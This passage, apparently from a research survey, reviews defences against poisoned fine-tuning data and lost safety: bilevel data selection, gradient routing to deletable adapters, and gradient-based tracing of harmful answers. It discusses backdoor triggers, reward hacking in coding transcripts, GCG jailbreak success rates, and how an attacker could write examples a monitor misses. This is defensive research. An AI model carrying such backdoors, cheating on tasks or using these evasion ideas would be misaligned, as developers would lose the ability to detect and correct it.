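The inner problem trains a model on the weighted examples, and the outer problem adjusts the weights so that the trained model does well on the trusted set. The developer then keeps the examples with the highest weights. The method was designed to preserve refusals, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses it as a baseline for medical data. The method might miss a backdoor, because the refusals in the trusted set don't contain the trigger.

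### Confining data to weights that the developer can delete

Instead of choosing which examples to train on, a developer can choose which weights each example may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing the output *a* of some part of the network with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient back. The network's output is the same for any m, but an example with m = 0 cannot change the weights through *a*. To use this for removing a behavior, the developer adds spare neurons to the model, lets suspect examples update mainly those neurons and deletes them after training.

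The developer may not need to identify every suspect example, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they used gradient routing to confine what a model learned about the word "California" to one dimension of its internal state, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. In another experiment, they tried to make a small model bad at stories about forests. When only some of those stories were labeled, gradient routing worked better than filtering out the labeled ones.

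In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They gave each model two adapters. Examples that a monitor flagged updated only one adapter, which the researchers later deleted, and most other examples updated both.

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating transcripts were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing did so on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent, and one with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80 percent. Without that prompt, most methods produced models that cheated on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, so it is unclear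 how much routing helped. The researchers trained only one model per method.

Neither team tested refusals or poisoned data, and no published test of certificates, trusted sets or gradient routing appears to measure honesty. An attacker's data would also be harder to defend against than the cheating transcripts, because Ward and colleagues chose at random which transcripts to label, whereas an attacker would write examples that the monitor misses. They acknowledge that their method fails when what the deleted adapter learns from flagged examples does not carry over to unflagged ones.

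A developer could avoid relying on a monitor by sending all unverified data to the removable adapter. Deleting the adapter would then also remove any useful skills learned from that data, while keeping it would leave any backdoor in place. A compromise would be to use the adapter for ordinary conversation and turn it off when the model can send email or run code. The attacker's data might still affect the model indirectly when the adapter is off, because Ward's method trains the permanent adapter on most of the trusted examples while the removable one is active, so what the removable one has learned can affect the permanent one.

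### Tracing lost safety to particular examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, start from harmful answers and look for the training examples that made them more likely. An example gets a high score if training on it would move the weights in the same direction as training on the harmful answers. Full gradients take up too much space, so the researchers use only the last four blocks of the model and compress each layer's gradient into two vectors, *u* and *v*, of 32 numbers each. The score for a training example z and a harmful answer h is the sum over layers of

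[u(z) · u(h)] × [v(z) · v(h)].

Processing all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight GPUs.

The first test of the method used models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The method had to distinguish 6,000 insecure programs from 6,000 similar secure ones using only the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Given one program of each kind, it scored the insecure one higher 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 percent for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50 percent.

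Even the better result, 86.5 percent, would leave an investigator with many false leads if the poison were rare. With 100 poisoned examples among 100,000, about 13,500 clean examples would rank above the average poisoned one. Openly harmful examples are easier to trace. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect precision in finding 250 of them among 4,750 clean ones, but a content filter might have found those too.

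Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20 percent of Tulu 3 that scored highest against a set of 43,469 unsafe answers. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on models trained on the remaining data. The jailbreaks were found by GCG, the search algorithm that also defeated StruQ.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
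| 20% removed by a language model judge | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| 20% removed by gradient score | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The gradient scores detected something the judge missed, but most of the successful jailbreaks still worked. The removed data included many arithmetic word problems and transcripts of code that failed to run, and no attacker had written any of it to do harm. The researchers suggest that the same method could find data that encourages sycophancy, but they did not test this.

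Some losses of safety may not come from any particular training examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples at a time. In one setting, attacks succeeded 83.0 percent of the time after training on random examples and 54.2 percent after training on the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Selecting examples this way helped, but ordinary fine-tuning still weakened refusals substantially.

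Tracing an attack has an advantage over preventing one because the developer has a real failure to work from and doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. If a user reports a strange phrase that makes the model answer harmful requests, the developer can score training examples by how much they push the model toward that answer to that prompt. Records of where the data came from would then show who supplied the highest-scoring examples. The developer could confirm the cause by retraining without that data and checking whether the phrase still works. Reddy and colleagues propose their method for this kind of investigation, but they have not tested it on a planted backdoor.

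Partition and vote could narrow the search for poisoned data. If 12 of 50 models comply when the phrase is present and the other 38 refuse, the developer can start with the data that those 12 trained on. After finding the poison, the developer has to retrain only the models whose training data contained it. Sosnin and colleagues describe SISA, an existing method that similarly retrains only part of a system when someone asks for their data to be removed.
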